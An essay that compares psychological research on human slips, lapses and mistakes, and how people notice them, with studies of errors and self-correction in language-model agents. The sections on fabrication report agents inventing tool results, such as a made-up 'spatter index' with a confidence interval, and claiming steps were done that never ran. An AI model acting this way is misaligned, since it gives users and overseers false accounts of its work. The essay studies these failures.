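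One comparison did show a significant difference. When Alexander divided the errors by level of performance, pilots had noticed 12 of their 24 knowledge-based errors themselves, but only 3 of 29 rule-based errors and 31 of 164 skill-based ones. This surprised Alexander because earlier work had suggested that errors in solving new problems were the hardest to notice. The proposed explanation is that people who apply a familiar rule feel sure of it and don't look for evidence against it, while people working by trial and error know they may be wrong and keep checking.

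This may well be true, but it doesn't fit the database study, in which people missed knowledge-based mistakes at least as often as rule-based ones in both conditions. That study is better evidence because it counted errors that nobody noticed, while Alexander's figure is based on 24 reports that pilots chose to write. A pilot who has just discovered something unexpected about the autopilot may be especially likely to report it.

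When crews noticed errors without help from the ground, routine checks revealed 17 of 36 lapses, 12 of 37 mistakes and 5 of 17 slips. Crews noticed mistakes about as often (13 of 37) from the outcome of an action, other than a change in how the aircraft was flying. These differences between the kinds of error were not significant either, and with so few slips, only a very large difference would have been.

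### Wrong diagnoses in emergencies

Operators of nuclear power plants must diagnose a problem before choosing a response, so they can err in the diagnosis or in carrying out the response. In 1984, David Woods analysed how crews handled simulated emergencies. Blavier and colleagues report, without giving figures, that operators in his study easily noticed their own errors of execution but needed an outsider to identify errors of diagnosis. A later synthesis, which Woods and colleagues describe, covered both simulated and actual emergencies and found that the people who corrected wrong assessments of the plant's state were mainly other crew members with a fresh view.

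These results matter because the operators were doing something close to their real work, under pressure, and because a simulator lets researchers see errors that nobody reports. Neither summary gives detection rates, so we can't compare the size of the gap with Allwood's. Some operators may also have revised their own diagnoses, since the account of the later synthesis includes the word "mainly".

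Woods and colleagues call it fixation when a person forms a reasonable view of the situation from the first evidence and then keeps to it when later evidence points elsewhere. The person may overlook the later evidence, or may notice it and explain it away.

In one of their cases, a patient's blood pressure fell during heart surgery because a drug was flowing freely through an infusion device. The physicians had switched the device off when its alarm sounded a second time, so they believed it was delivering nothing. Its display had also indicated this, and a metal shield hid the emptying bag. They treated the low blood pressure successfully without finding its cause. Someone looked at the nearly empty bag only when they went to hang another drug on the same stand.

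The physicians were wrong about the device, but their belief explained what they could see, and they had an urgent problem to deal with. Their mistake was hard to notice partly because of how they were thinking and partly because the equipment hid the evidence. With a transparent cover, they might have noticed the mistake within a minute. A low detection rate for wrong diagnoses may therefore partly reflect the equipment people were using.

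### Which mistakes people miss

The evidence for Reason's claim is best for people working at a desk, at their own pace, on problems that have a right answer. Even there, the gap ranges from about 2 percentage points for knowledge-based mistakes in the first database condition, to 35 for solution-method errors in Allwood's study, to 85 or more for modelling errors in Panko's rough figures. The simulated emergencies also support the claim for trained crews who misjudge the state of a complex system, but without numbers. Nobody in these studies counted all the slips and all the mistakes in ordinary work outside the laboratory, so the claim is plausible there but not established.

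The claim that people catch slips more often than mistakes also doesn't apply equally to all mistakes. The results for rule-based mistakes conflict. People missed them about as often as slips and lapses in both database conditions, but missed nearly half of the errors in Allwood's study that Alexander considers rule-based. The two groups of researchers may have classified errors differently. The evidence is somewhat stronger for knowledge-based mistakes, since people missed many more of them than slips in one condition and slightly more in the other.

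How visibly wrong the result is may explain some of this variation. In Panko's figures for proofreading, readers find about 85% to 95% of spelling errors that produce a non-word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that produce another real word, such as "love" for "live". Both can be slips of a single letter, but the second kind still looks like English. Similarly, a mistake can be easy to catch if its consequences are absurd. Someone who chooses the wrong formula, applies it correctly and gets a negative number of patients will probably notice.

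People are least likely to catch a mistake about what they were supposed to do. Panko's modelling errors include wrong requirements, which can lead someone to build a spreadsheet that calculates the wrong thing even though every formula works. Alexander describes the equivalent for pilots, who get most of their targets from air traffic control. A pilot who misunderstands a clearance will set the wrong altitude believing it is right, fly to it and see the expected number on the instruments. Alexander considers it impossible for that pilot to notice the error by comparing what the aircraft is doing with what they believe the controller wants.

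## Slips, lapses and mistakes in language-model agents

To tell a slip from a mistake, we have to know what the person intended, as something separate from what they did. Researchers can usually ask people what they meant to do. With a language-model agent, we first have to decide what counts as its intention. It could be the user's instruction, the plan the model writes in its context, or some state inside the model.

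### What could count as an agent's intention

The user's instruction shows whether an agent has made an error, but it doesn't help much in sorting errors into slips, lapses and mistakes. If the user's intention counts as the agent's, an agent that archives the calendar year instead of the financial year has departed from a correct intention, so it has made a slip. Almost every other error would then also count as a slip rather than a mistake.

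The written plan shows whether an error is a mistake or a slip. Archiving the calendar year as planned is a mistake, while running a command on a different folder from the one in the reasoning is a slip. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) use this comparison of plan and action in a tool for diagnosing failed runs, where "action mismatch" means an action that contradicts the reasoning before it.

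Contradictions between what a model decides and what it does can be rare. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play poker and write their decision on a separate line before giving the command that the game software carried out. The command contradicted the decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Wang instead used a simple program to find the decision in the models' ordinary prose, the rate appeared to be 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini, but the program often mistook an option the model had only considered for its decision. A high count of slips may therefore just mean that the researcher misread the models' intentions.

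Repeating one of four words is also easier than using a website. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents given plans written by people completed only 38.5% of them. But the failures weren't necessarily slips. An agent told to "open the order history" still has to work out which link leads there, and if it decides on the wrong link and clicks it, it has made a mistake about a smaller step.

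Wang's experiment shows the same difficulty. In some runs, the model also had to write down its chance of winning, the pot odds (the cost of staying in as a share of the resulting pot) and the rule it was following. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%. The rule it had just restated required a raise, but it wrote "call" and called. The error was a mistake if the action is compared with the written decision, which it matched, but it looks more like a slip if the action is compared with the rule.

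Haiku misapplied its own rule in this way in about 11% of its decisions, and 99.5% of these errors were too cautious. In a separate comparison, an instruction to apply the rule mechanically reduced the error rate from 13.9% to 6.8%. The consistent direction of the errors doesn't rule out slips, because people's slips also tend to follow habit, as when they write last year's date in January.

Some harnesses use one model to plan and another to act, so it is unclear whose intention an error should be judged against. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared what the planner and the actor took the current state of the task to be. The rate of disagreement was 26.5% with Claude Opus 5 in both roles and 41.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. It fell to 9.6% and 2.5%, respectively, when the models received a text description of the screen instead of a screenshot. Disagreement was also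 common when the actor followed every step it was given, so an actor can do exactly what the planner wrote while one of them is wrong about which page is open.

An internal state would be closest to what psychologists mean by an intention, but it is the hardest to identify. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for such a state in four small open models that could use a calculator or a search engine. They counted a tool as necessary if the model got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. By this standard, the models used a tool needlessly, or failed to use one they needed, on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions.

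Cheng and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model needed the tool. In the two models they traced in detail, the probe's prediction was right for most of the wrong choices, but the model acted against it. They call this a knowing-doing gap. If the model really had "known" that it needed the calculator, not using it would resemble a slip or a lapse.

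However, the probe learned to predict which questions a model gets wrong, and it might do so from something as simple as the length of a sum. A model can also contain information that plays no part in its decision. Making Qwen3-8B follow the probe cut its wrong choices in arithmetic from 41.6% to 9.4%, which shows that the information is useful, but not that it was an intention. There is other evidence that models compare their output with an earlier internal state, and such a state would be a better candidate for an intention.

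Written reasoning may also help a model's actions match its judgements. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared how often models judged the need for a tool correctly but acted wrongly with how often they judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks that always required a tool, the first was more common by 42.6 percentage points in one version of Qwen3-235B, and by 2.0 points in the version that reasons before it answers.

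From here on, we use the user's goal to judge whether an agent has made an error, and what the agent wrote before acting to judge which kind it was. This is a practical choice, since people can read the written plan but usually cannot read the agent's internal state. If the agent wrote nothing relevant, the kind of error remains unknown.

### Four hard cases

The table shows how the category changes with the choice of intention.

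| Event | User's instruction | Written plan | Internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent clicks beside the "Save" button | Slip | Slip, if the plan was to click "Save" | Slip or mistake, depending on where the model took the button to be |
| The agent reports a tool result that no tool returned | Lapse, because the tool never ran | Lapse, if the plan was to run the tool | Unknown |
| The agent sends an email to a placeholder address | Slip | Lapse, if the plan was to replace it; mistake, if the agent took it for the real address | Unknown |
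| The agent omits a step because the harness removed the instruction | Lapse | No departure from the remaining plan | Lapse only if some trace of the instruction survives |

A person who clicks beside a button usually knows where it is, but their hand misses. When an agent clicks by position, the model produces a pair of coordinates and the harness clicks exactly there. The model may have located the button wrongly, which would be a false belief about the screen, or located it correctly and produced the wrong coordinates. The trajectory won't show which unless the model wrote down where it thought the button was.

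The interface also affects which errors we see. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, agents often produced invalid actions when they had to write out both the action and its target. They did this much less often when choosing from a numbered list of actions, but then tended to choose arbitrarily when unsure. Unlike an invalid action, which produces an error message, an arbitrary choice may look deliberate.

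Invented tool results can be detailed. *AgentAM* (2026) describes a metal 3D-printing agent and reports tests in which the model had no access to its prediction tools. In 80.4% of these runs, the model wrote out a tool call as ordinary text. In 17.5%, it also wrote a result and reported the invented values as real output. One was a "spatter index" of 1.41, with a confidence interval.

The harness can contribute to this. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 wrong answers that commercial models gave without any tool having run. In 462 of them, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same output. The harness gave priority to the final answer and ended the run before making the call. It would be odd to say that the model forgot the call, since it had written it, but it went on to answer without waiting for the result.

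Agents often use placeholders because a request leaves out a detail. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, describes a study in which models tended to make up plausible values for missing details instead of asking the user. Suppose the owner never gave the accountant's address and the agent writes to "accountant@example.com". The error is a lapse if the agent wrote "I'll use a placeholder for now" in its reasoning and then forgot to replace the address, and a mistake if it wrote "the accountant's address is accountant@example.com", though often it will have written neither.

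When a long run outgrows the context, the harness drops or summarises earlier messages, and instructions can be lost. If the request to email the accountant is lost, the agent may finish everything it can still see and stop. From the owner's point of view this is a lapse, and it fits Reason's description of a lapse as a failure of storage, although it was the harness that failed to store the instruction.

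Bi and colleagues distinguish "insufficient context", where the model's input lacks essential information, from "context miss", where the information is there but the model overlooks it. This distinction is hard to make with people, because nobody can list what is in a person's memory at a given moment. It matters in practice because an engineer who forgets an oil filler cap may remember it in the crew room, whereas an agent whose harness has removed an instruction can get it back only if the harness restores it or the agent looks it up.

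### Whether fabrication has a human counterpart

Invented tool results may have no human counterpart, because people usually know when they are making up a measurement. If an engineer reports a confidence interval for an analysis that never took place, we call it fraud, which is a violation rather than an error. A model can produce the same report without any sign of intending to deceive. Text that looks like a tool call is usually followed by text that looks like a result, so a model trained to continue text may supply the result itself. If so, Reason's categories don't fit the invented result, because it is neither a departure from a plan nor the product of a considered belief.

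But people do sincerely fill gaps in memory with what they expect. A bookkeeper who emails the accountant every month may say "yes, I sent it" the one time they forgot. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) uses the term "execution hallucination" for an agent's claim to have completed steps it never carried out. To an observer, this looks the same as the bookkeeper's lapse and false memory.

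*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents with tools that failed in various ways. The agents fabricated mostly in runs where they had retried the failed call once or not at all. When a tool returned only part of the data, they almost never called it again. DeepSeek fabricated least overall, but still did so in 27.2% of these partial-data runs. People make much the same ordinary mistake when they treat incomplete information as complete, for example by adding up only the first page of a two-page bank statement.

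"Fabrication" therefore seems to cover several things. Trusting partial data is a mistake, and reporting a forgotten step as done is a lapse followed by a false report. The invented spatter index has no good counterpart among people's honest errors, at least in everyday work, and is best kept as a separate category. Inventing a result also makes errors harder to notice from their results, because a result the model made up is likely to be the expected one.

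### Where published taxonomies draw the lines

Most classifications sort agents' errors by the stage or component in which they occurred. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sorts 841 errors from 148 agent runs into reasoning errors, system execution errors, and planning and coordination errors. These categories do not correspond to mistakes and slips, although their names suggest that they do. System execution errors include faults such as missing passwords and overloaded services, which may not be the agent's errors. Invented tool outputs count as reasoning errors, and forgotten instructions as planning errors.

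One example from Deshpande and colleagues is close to a textbook slip. The agent wrote that it would now call a search agent with a detailed task, but its code only printed the task on the screen. They label this a "tool selection error", which they class under reasoning. The same label would fit an agent that thought carefully and chose the wrong tool, so it doesn't distinguish slips from mistakes.

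In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) draw directly on the study of human reliability to divide an agent's "cognitive errors" into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. They say that these terms describe visible behaviour without implying a human-like mind. Failures of action execution include badly formed commands, which are often slips, and failures to act, which may be lapses. Forgetting a goal counts as a failure of decision-making, as does misreading what the user wanted. Reason's lapses are therefore split between action execution and decision-making, and the decision-making category also contains mistakes.

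Ezell and colleagues' action execution category also includes "failure of error monitoring", such as not responding to feedback from a tool. Researchers who study human error distinguish making an error from failing to notice it. Listing both together suits an accident investigator, who wants every cause, but makes it harder to work out what proportion of errors an agent notices.

Albayaydh and colleagues group the failures in their 27 papers into six clusters: tool use, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and faulty measurement by benchmarks. They conclude that turning an intention into a command is a source of failure separate from planning, which is the closest they come to distinguishing slips from mistakes. But their tool-use cluster includes invented values, which may come from a false belief. Their long-task cluster includes agents that lose track of the objective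 while the relevant information is still in the context, which resembles a lapse.

Several classifications leave out errors that agents correct. *Aegis* (2025), which is based on 142 failed runs, doesn't count a mistyped command if the agent fixed it and the outcome was unaffected. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) doesn't label a mistake as an error if the agent recovered from it. This is reasonable for explaining why runs fail, but these classifications, like pilots' incident reports, can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

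### People and models on the same games

Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, counted both corrected and uncorrected errors by people and models playing the same games. The 25 games come from ARC-AGI-3, a test for AI systems made up of puzzles on coloured grids. The games have no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by pressing keys or clicking and watching what changes. Sixty-four paid participants thought aloud while they played, and a reminder appeared if they were silent for about ten seconds.

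The comparison of errors covers 144 completed runs by people and 119 by models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models worked in harnesses that gave them extra help. One harness stored what the model had seen so the model could look it up later, and others had the model build a working simulation of the game.

Liu and colleagues distinguished three kinds of error. An execution deviation, which is a slip, occurred when the player's input differed from what they meant to do, as when someone clicked just outside a button. A failed plan was an attempt that didn't achieve a stated goal. One participant meant to position an orange object and then a yellow one, but moving the yellow one also moved the orange one. A wrong belief was a false rule that the player had accepted, not merely guessed at. One participant thought a shape had to enter another before it could change length, and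 later found that clicking its end was enough. Wrong beliefs are mistakes, as are many failed plans, though some of those plans may have been sensible experiments. The classification had no separate category for lapses.

| Kind of error | Corrected by people | Corrected by models with harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Execution deviations | 134 of 136 (98.5%) | 6 of 7 (85.7%) |
| Failed plans | 916 of 1,002 (91.4%) | 728 of 822 (88.6%) |
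| Wrong beliefs | 11 of 15 (73.3%) | 451 of 593 (76.1%) |

The figures for people fit Reason's claim that slips are easier to catch than mistakes. Models also recovered from failed plans more often than they corrected wrong beliefs. People and models differ by only about three percentage points on each of these two kinds of error.

Two of the six cells, the models' seven execution deviations and the people's fifteen wrong beliefs, are too small to support firm conclusions. If the models had corrected one fewer deviation, their rate would have been 71%. If we treat the errors as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correction rate is about 49% to 97% for the models' deviations and about 48% to 89% for the people's wrong beliefs. So we can't say whether models correct slips less often than people do, or whether people correct wrong beliefs less often than models do.

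People and models differ more in how many errors they make per run than in how often they correct them. Both had about seven failed plans per run, but people made about one execution deviation per run, while models made one in every seventeen runs. The low rate for models is plausible, since a model that names a key can't press the one next to it, and it agrees with the low rates in Wang's poker experiment.

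Models had about five recorded wrong beliefs per run, while people had one in every ten runs. This fiftyfold gap probably overstates how much more often models misunderstood the games. Liu and colleagues point out that models state their beliefs in reasoning, notes and code, where a researcher can check them, while people leave much of their understanding unspoken. People were also more likely to say that they didn't understand a rule (79 times, compared with 29 for models), and such remarks didn't count as wrong beliefs.

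The table includes only successful runs, which probably raises the correction rates. A player who never abandoned a false belief about the goal would be unlikely to finish the game, so the uncorrected error would not be counted. The comparison leaves out participants who gave up or ran out of time, as well as six unsuccessful runs with these harnesses. It also leaves out the models that played without such a harness, many of which did not finish. The models did not have equal computing budgets or equally visible reasoning, and Liu and colleagues call their comparisons descriptive. They report checking the accuracy of several other annotations by hand, but not the error annotations.

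A correction rate isn't quite a detection rate either, since a player may notice an error and fail to correct it, or take the right action by chance without noticing the error. The counts also don't separate errors that players noticed while acting from those they noticed afterwards. The participant who clicked just outside a button made a slip, but noticed it from its result. They saw that nothing had happened and moved the pointer slightly.

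## Noticing an error while acting

The player who clicked just outside a button noticed the error because nothing on the screen changed. Action-based detection happens sooner, such as when a typist feels a finger hit the wrong key. According to Blavier and colleagues, the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt suggested in 1978 that people can detect some typing errors before making them.

### How people notice a wrong movement

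A typist can usually see the screen and hear the keys, so researchers can't easily tell how the typist noticed an error. Psychologists therefore often study simpler tasks. In a typical one, a coloured light comes on and the participant presses a button as quickly as possible, with the right thumb if the light is blue and the left if it is yellow. The rule is easy to understand, so nearly all the errors are slips made in a hurry.

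Rabbitt's early experiments showed that people could correct most of their wrong button presses without any outside signal (reviewed in Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq, *Errors and Action Monitoring*, 2020). People also corrected an error faster than they responded to a light. In a later experiment, a correct response took 382 milliseconds on average, while a correction came only 179 milliseconds after the error. The thumb muscle starts to contract at least 70 milliseconds before the button goes down, so the correction began roughly 110 milliseconds after the error. People must have detected the error even earlier, perhaps while they were making it.

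People also stop many wrong movements before pressing a button. Electrodes on the hand show that 15% to 20% of correct responses follow a small burst of activity in the muscle of the wrong thumb, too weak to press the button. *Detecting and correcting partial errors* (Rochet, Spieser and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people notice these "partial errors". Eighteen students each did up to 2,304 trials, and after each trial they rated how sure they were that they had made one. The fifteen whose ratings could be fully analysed reported only about a third of their partial errors. They almost never reported one that had not happened (1.6%), so they were not guessing. They were more likely to notice a partial error when the burst was larger or the correction took longer.

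A partial error is, by definition, a wrong movement that the person stopped. Blavier and colleagues mention studies in which people made ten times as many partial errors as full ones and corrected all the partial ones, but because of that definition, the 100% correction rate is not a detection rate. We can get a better estimate from Rochet and colleagues' figures by treating every wrong press as a wrong movement that the person failed to stop. When the light appeared on the side of the wrong hand, people made partial errors on 18.0% of trials and pressed the wrong button on 7.8%. When it appeared on the correct side, the figures were 7.5% and 2.7%. People therefore stopped roughly 70% of the wrong movements they had started in both cases.

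Brain recordings suggest how people detect errors while acting. A signal called the error-related negativity begins before the wrong button press registers and peaks about 50 milliseconds after it. A later signal, the error positivity, follows 200 to 500 milliseconds after the error and is more closely related to awareness of it. Partial errors produce only the early signal, which fits the finding that people correct many of them without being aware of them.

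People can also notice an error without the early brain signal. In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* (Dumsky, Maier and colleagues, 2025), people pressed one of three keys to classify a letter in the middle of a row. The letters on either side always belonged to a different key. In a third of the trials, a mask hid the middle letter completely, so people could not know which key was right, but they did know that the key for the surrounding letters was wrong. Most participants could report having pressed that key by accident, and their brains then produced the later signal but not the early one.

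The early signal therefore seems to depend on the brain already representing the correct response. If so, it can help people notice slips but not mistakes, in which that representation is itself wrong. In Dumsky and colleagues' experiment, people noticed the error by using a separate rule they knew about which key could not be right.

Some evidence of early detection comes from more skilled activities. *Nobody Is Perfect* reports that pianists' brain activity differed about 100 milliseconds before they pressed a wrong key. However, *Predictive error detection in pianists* (Maidhof, Pitkäniemi and Tervaniemi, 2013) points out that the right and wrong notes in earlier piano studies also differed in tempo, which might explain some of the difference in brain activity.

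### When the fingers and the screen disagree

In 2010, the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump found a way to distinguish what typists detect through their fingers from what they detect on the screen. While people typed, the computer sometimes inserted an error into a correctly typed word and sometimes corrected an error they had made. The typists tended to believe the screen, reporting errors the computer had inserted but not errors it had corrected.

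But the typists slowed down briefly after their own errors, as people usually do, even when the screen hid those errors, and did not slow down after the inserted ones. *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing* describes Logan and Crump's explanation, in which an outer loop relies on the screen and an inner loop controls the fingers. The inner loop had registered the real errors, but the typists based their reports on the outer loop.

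Slowing down does not necessarily mean that a typist has noticed an error. Vidal and colleagues attribute it partly to a brief reaction to something unexpected, which can make the next response worse, and partly to greater caution later. Still, the typists' fingers must have been responding to the keystroke itself, because the screen showed the opposite.

The experiment is also a reason to be careful with what people say about their own typing. In *Typing Style*, both practised ten-finger typists and others said they used the screen more than any other source to detect errors. This may be true of the errors they were aware of. But if the inner loop can register an error without the typist being able to report it, a questionnaire will underestimate how much people rely on their fingers.

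### What a model could notice as it writes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

A low token probability can be a sign of an error. Suppose an agent is about to name an archive folder, and the model gives the correct name a probability of 97%, but the software picks a token with a probability of 1%. This would resemble a slip, and a harness with access to the probabilities could flag it. But a low probability can also be harmless, since a sentence may have many good phrasings. And an agent that has misunderstood "last year" may write the wrong dates with a probability close to 100%. Like the early brain signal, token probabilities are more useful for finding slips than mistakes.

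The context normally contains only the token that the software picked, without its probability. But as the model processes later text, it can use its internal activity from earlier positions, including the activity that led to each prediction. In principle, it could then compare what it was about to write with what is now in the context.

A model can also correct itself in writing. It might write the wrong folder name in its reasoning, then "wait, that's last year's folder", and then the right name. This is the easiest kind of error detection for people to observe.

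A model in the basic agent loop can only add text, so it can't delete an error the way a typist can delete a wrong letter. Whatever it has written stays in the context and affects everything that follows. Models learn to produce text that fits what came before, so after making a false statement, they are more likely to make others that agree with it. Researchers described this effect in 2024 and called it "snowballing".

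Tool calls leave even less room for correction. Their format is fixed, so a model usually can't write "wait, I meant the other folder" partway through, and the harness runs the call once it is finished. The model therefore has the best chance of noticing the error while reasoning before the call. Vidal and colleagues describe a similar problem in a French railway accident of 1985. A traffic controller sent a train onto a single track while another was coming the other way. The controller realised the error almost immediately but had no radio to reach the driver, and thirty-five people died.

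### Testing whether models correct themselves

In 2023 and 2024, researchers often tested self-correction by asking a model a question and then asking it to review its answer. The results were mostly discouraging. Some researchers found that models gave themselves poor feedback unless they had access to the correct answers. Others found that models could correct errors in their reasoning when told where they were, but could not find the errors on their own.

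Such failures are hard to interpret because a model may lack the knowledge to recognise an error, or may have it and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these possibilities by showing models the same error in two places. In one version, the model replies to a user message that contains a question and a wrong answer. In the other, the user message contains only the question, and Tsui inserts the wrong answer at the start of the model's reply. The model then continues the reply as if it had written the error itself.

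Tsui used three sets of problems. The first has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as "What is 1 + 1?" answered with "3". The second has 1,313 school mathematics problems into which another model, GPT-4.1, introduced errors of understanding, planning or calculation. The third has 448 harder problems with models' own errors. A separate model judged whether each continuation reached the correct final answer.

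The self-correction blind spot is the share of a model's success with the user's errors that disappears when the errors are in its own reply:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with errors in the model's reply ÷ success rate with errors in the user's message)

On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer in 99.7% of cases when the error was the user's and in 42.7% when the error was in its own reply. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.427 ÷ 0.997, or 57.2%. Tsui sets the blind spot to zero if a model never reaches the right answer when the error is the user's.

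Across fourteen open models that had not been trained to reason at length, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. This doesn't mean that the models left 64.5% of errors uncorrected. A model that corrects 90% of the user's errors and 30% of its own has the same blind spot as one that corrects 60% and 20%. The success rates themselves are therefore worth seeing:

| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" |
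|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The last column shows the results after Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without further training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models clearly had the knowledge to correct most of these errors, especially on the trivial questions.

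The pattern also appeared in larger models and outside mathematics. Averaged over the three sets, the blind spot was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In tests of logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects, four open models had an average blind spot of 62.8%.

There are two reasons not to read these numbers as detection rates. First, the two versions differ in more than who made the error. A user who writes "the answer is 3" is waiting for a reply, while a model that has just written it can reasonably stop. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of authorship from the effect of position in the conversation. Second, a model can also reach the right answer by solving the problem again, without noticing that anything was wrong.

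The tests of "Wait" don't show how often it makes a model abandon a right answer, because every problem in the three sets contains an error. A model that always changed its answer might therefore do well. People in Rochet and colleagues' experiment rarely reported partial errors that hadn't happened, but these tests provide no comparable figure for models. Tsui also added "Wait" just after a known error. A harness that added it to every answer, whether or not anything looked wrong, would be carrying out a routine check.

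### What happens with a model's own errors

The first two sets of problems contain planted errors, and the errors in the third were not generally the tested model's own. Tsui therefore also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected in mathematics and factual answers. When Tsui showed these errors to the same models as if they came from the user, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them.

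The blind-spot formula is not useful here because Tsui selected only errors that the models had failed to correct, so their success rate in their own replies was necessarily zero. The 4.3% to 10.8% is a minimum estimate of the share of these errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, since they might have caught more under other conditions.

Even so, the results differ greatly from those for planted errors. When these models left an error of their own uncorrected, presenting it as someone else's usually didn't help them catch it. Many of the problems were very hard, but even without the two hardest sets of math problems, the models caught only about 10% to 13% of these errors.

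The distinction between slips and mistakes may explain this. "1 + 1 = 3" resembles a slip because none of these models would normally write it. When a small model fails at a difficult problem, it may not know how to solve it, and its error is more like a mistake. The model then has no better answer to compare with the wrong one, whoever appears to have written it. The 64.5% figure probably reflects how models treat slip-like errors more than how they treat the errors that most often lead to wrong answers.

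### Why models leave such errors alone

Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to training data. Developers usually teach a model to answer questions by training it on examples of good replies, and people prefer polished replies to ones that go wrong and then recover. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in several collections of such examples. In the ordinary collections, more than half of the replies contained none. In two collections written by reasoning models, the median reply contained 30 in one and 170 in the other.

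Tsui then trained one model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 5,306 examples from the collection with a median of 30. Its blind spot fell by 76.0%. On the school mathematics problems, it corrected 36.3% of the errors in its own replies, up from 1.9%. Part of the fall in the blind spot came from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors (55.6%, down from 65.2%), but this change was much smaller than the improvement on its own errors. Over 98% of the examples were not mathematical, which suggests that the model learned a general habit of reconsidering rather than more mathematics.

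In another experiment, Tsui measured the models' internal activity at the end of an error, and took the average difference in activity between errors in the model's reply and errors in the user's message. Subtracting a multiple of this difference while the model processed its own reply made the activity more like that for a user's error. With a moderate adjustment, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 25.8% of the school mathematics errors in its own replies, up from 1.9%. A random adjustment of the same size had no effect. So where an error appears affects whether the model corrects it, though the adjustment closed only about two-fifths of the gap between how often the model corrected its own errors and how often it corrected the user's.

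"Wait" seems to work differently, because it hardly changed the models' activity along this direction. The blind spot may therefore have at least two causes, though Tsui tested these internal explanations in only two models.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a single mathematical cause instead. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state. Whether it grows or fades as the model keeps writing depends on the spectral radius, ρ, which describes how the disturbance changes under repeated processing. If ρ is at least 1, the disturbance persists and the model has a blind spot; otherwise it fades and there is none. According to their theory, a word such as "Wait" triggers self-correction if its effect on the internal state, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ).

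This theory has serious problems. In Tsui's experiment, both errors are text in the context, but Petrova and Vejsiu treat the model's error as an internal disturbance and the user's as a fixed input. It is also unclear why a fading disturbance should lead to a correction, since the wrong words would still be in the context and the model could stop being affected by the error without noticing it.

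Petrova and Vejsiu's argument for "Wait" fails because it is inconsistent. In their proof, they derive that the word's effect must be smaller than the threshold, then conclude that it must be larger. They explain the success of "Wait" using a ρ of 0.95, but under their theory a model with that value has no blind spot. They estimate values of 1.22 and 1.31 for the models with large blind spots, and they say the threshold doesn't apply at those values.

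Their experimental results are too inconsistent to support the theory. They report a blind spot of 64.5% across their four language models without any intervention, which is exactly Tsui's average for fourteen models. But their separate figures for the four are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average about 36%. Until someone resolves these contradictions, Tsui's evidence about training data is a much better guide to the cause of the blind spot.

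### Models trained to reason

The discouraging results of 2023 and 2024 mostly don't apply to newer models, because developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering. A common method is to let a model try many problems and reward it when its final answer is right. An attempt that goes wrong and then recovers earns the same reward as one that was right throughout, so the model can learn to reconsider its earlier steps.

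Tsui found that reasoning models had small blind spots. Some had negative ones, meaning they handled errors in their own replies slightly better than errors from elsewhere. After an error in a school mathematics problem, the reasoning model QwQ-32B began with "Wait" 72.5% of the time, without anyone adding the word for it.

The most convincing comparison uses Qwen3-14B, which can answer with or without reasoning first. When its own reply contained errors, it reached the correct answer 11.7% of the time without reasoning and 84.3% with it. Adding "Wait" raised the rate without reasoning to 86.8%. The model was the same throughout, so a difference in what it had learned can't explain these results.

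The improvement was less consistent in a small model that DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of a larger one. Its blind spot almost disappeared on the harder mathematics problems but was still 49% on the trivial questions. A model may have learned to reconsider long calculations but not one-line answers.

Also, not every "Wait" or "However" marks a detected error. A reply with 170 such words is unlikely to contain 170 errors, and some of the words Tsui counted are common in ordinary prose. Reasoning models may reconsider partly out of habit, and find some errors because they check so often. In people, we would call this checking rather than noticing a slip while acting.

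The main benefit for an agent is that the model can reconsider before it makes a tool call. If it misspells a folder name in its reasoning and corrects it there, no file ends up in the wrong place. This kind of correction can also catch some mistakes in the plan, unlike a person's feeling of having hit the wrong key. But Tsui's experiments did not involve tools, so they don't show how often agents notice a wrong command before the harness runs it.

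### Having a signal and acting on it

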